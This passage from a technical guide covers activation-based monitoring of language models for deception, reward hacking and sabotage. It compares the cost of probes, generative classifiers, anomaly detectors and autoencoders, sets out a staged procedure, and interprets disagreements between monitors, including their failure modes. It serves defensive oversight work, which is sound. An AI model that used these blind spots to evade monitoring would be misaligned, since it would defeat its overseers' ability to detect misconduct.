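Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so anyone with the same input, the model's weights, and unlimited skill could do at least as well without a probe. But a real reviewing model can't work out another model's activations by reading a transcript, so a probe may still detect what the reviewer misses. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning missed, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found the same kind of advantage in detecting sabotage.

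### What each direction costs

A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications per token. A Gaussian generative classifier that only compares two classes can take the same number, since it reduces to the same formula. Checking whether the activation fits either class requires computing its Mahalanobis distance, which takes about 17 million multiplications with a full covariance matrix. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 8 billion multiplications an 8-billion-parameter model performs per token.

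Natural language autoencoders require far more compute. If the verbalizer is as large as the monitored model and generates 200 tokens, explaining one activation takes about 200 times as much compute as producing it. Explaining 50 activations from a 5,000-token response would take 10,000 tokens, twice the length of the response.

The costs in the table are estimates for a model of this size, not measurements.

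| Monitor | Multiplications | Delay | Labels needed for fitting | What a human reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 per token | Negligible | Examples with and without the concept | A score for each token |
| Generative classifier with a fit check | 17 million per token | Very small | Examples with and without the concept, and enough activations to estimate the covariance | Which hypothesis fits better, and whether either fits well |
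| Anomaly detector | 17 million per token | Very small | Trusted examples only | A distance from normal, with no reason |
| Natural language autoencoder | 1.6 trillion per explanation, plus reconstruction | Seconds | None, though checking its claims needs known cases | A readable explanation that may contain false claims |
| Reviewing model of similar size | 8 billion per token read or written | Usually seconds | None if prompted | A verdict with reasons based on the text |

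Capturing the activations takes little time or storage. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Gao measured no detectable delay when the model handled one request at a time and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight. The saved activations took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the text. These figures don't include running a probe.

The labels can cost more than the computation, and even the operator of an anomaly detector needs examples of misconduct to measure how much the detector catches. All of these monitors except the reviewing model require access to the activations, so a company that uses a closed model over the internet has to rely on the provider to run them.

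### A working procedure

The procedure below runs a decoding probe on all traffic and slower methods on a small part of it. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination, so each step includes the basis for it.

1. Decide what counts as one case, such as a whole task, and set the false alarm budget from the number of alarms that reviewers can handle. A false positive rate of 0.001% per token becomes about 1% for a 1,000-token turn if the errors are independent. *Evidence:* Gao's audit, and arithmetic.
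2. Run a linear probe on every token, average its scores over a short window and use the highest average as the score for the case. Set a loose threshold that only escalates cases. Block an action automatically only if it would be hard to undo, and then only until the second stage has finished. *Evidence:* the deployed cascades for the probe and the escalation, mostly from misuse. *Reasoning:* the rule about blocking.
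3. Send every flagged case to a reviewing model that sees the full exchange, since a reply in code can look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues found 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries with a classifier that saw both, against 0.019 with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, though these rates come from only 2 and 13 vulnerabilities. *Evidence:* limited, and from misuse.
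4. Run the generative classifier with its fit check on the flagged cases and on a random sample of the rest. Use a natural language autoencoder on a few tokens of the cases that remain unclear. *Reasoning:* these methods add information that a probe score lacks, but no published test shows that they improve the final decisions.
5. Have people judge the transcript and the record of actions before they see a written explanation of the activations. *Reasoning:* a fluent explanation with false details could bias their judgement.
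6. Insert known bad cases into the stream regularly and measure how many reach a reviewer. Random sampling can't replace this. If the probe misses one bad turn in a million, reviewing 10,000 random unflagged turns has only a 1% chance of including it. *Evidence:* OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The calculation is arithmetic.
7. Keep the monitors' scores out of training, and hold back at least one monitor that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the others. *Evidence:* the experiments on training against probes support the first part. *Loss of Oversight* recommends the second on the basis of expert interviews and analysis.

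The random sample is still useful for estimating how scores are distributed on harmless traffic. If the operator expects 100 false alarms a day and they occur independently, the daily count should usually stay between about 80 and 120. A count of 150 would then mean something has changed. In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters, so the operator should estimate the normal range from past traffic.

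The right fix depends on which test fails. If the inserted bad cases still score above the harmless ones but the false alarm rate has changed, a new threshold is enough. If the ranking has become worse, as often happens after fine-tuning, the probe needs to be realigned or refitted. Any update to the monitored model should trigger both tests before the new version goes into use. A new language, tool or file format should also trigger them, because it can make an encoding model of normal activations flag almost everything. The evidence for testing after updates is good, but the exact triggers are a matter of judgement.

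### When the two monitors disagree

A probe and a Gaussian generative classifier with the same weights differ only in their thresholds and the fit check. Disagreement between them is therefore more informative if the operator fits the two on different examples or gives the encoding model other features, such as topic and length.

| Probe | Encoding model | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
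| High | The deceptive prediction fits best | Deception, or a confound that affects both | Compare the report with the record of actions |
| High | The honest prediction fits well | The probe is detecting topic or length, or the encoding model describes deception badly | Review the text, and test the probe on honest cases with the same topic and length |
| Low | The deceptive prediction fits best | The probe has drifted or never learned this kind of deception, or the encoding model is wrong | Review the text, and run the known bad cases through both |
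| Low | Neither prediction fits | Unfamiliar misconduct, or harmless text of a new kind | Check for a new language or format, then review a sample |

These interpretations follow from how the monitors work, but no experiment has tested them as rules for deployment. The safest general policy is to let either monitor escalate a case and neither one clear it. Escalating on either alarm can double false alarms, so the two monitors have to split the allowed false-alarm rate, for example 0.005% each instead of 0.01% for a single monitor. Requiring both alarms would keep false alarms low, but two monitors that each catch 90% of bad cases would catch only 81% together if their misses were independent.

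Once a reviewer has settled a disagreement between monitors, the case is valuable training data because it separates two properties that usually occur together. It shouldn't also go into the test set used to set the threshold. Disagreements are unusual, so a threshold based on them would give the wrong false alarm rate for ordinary traffic.
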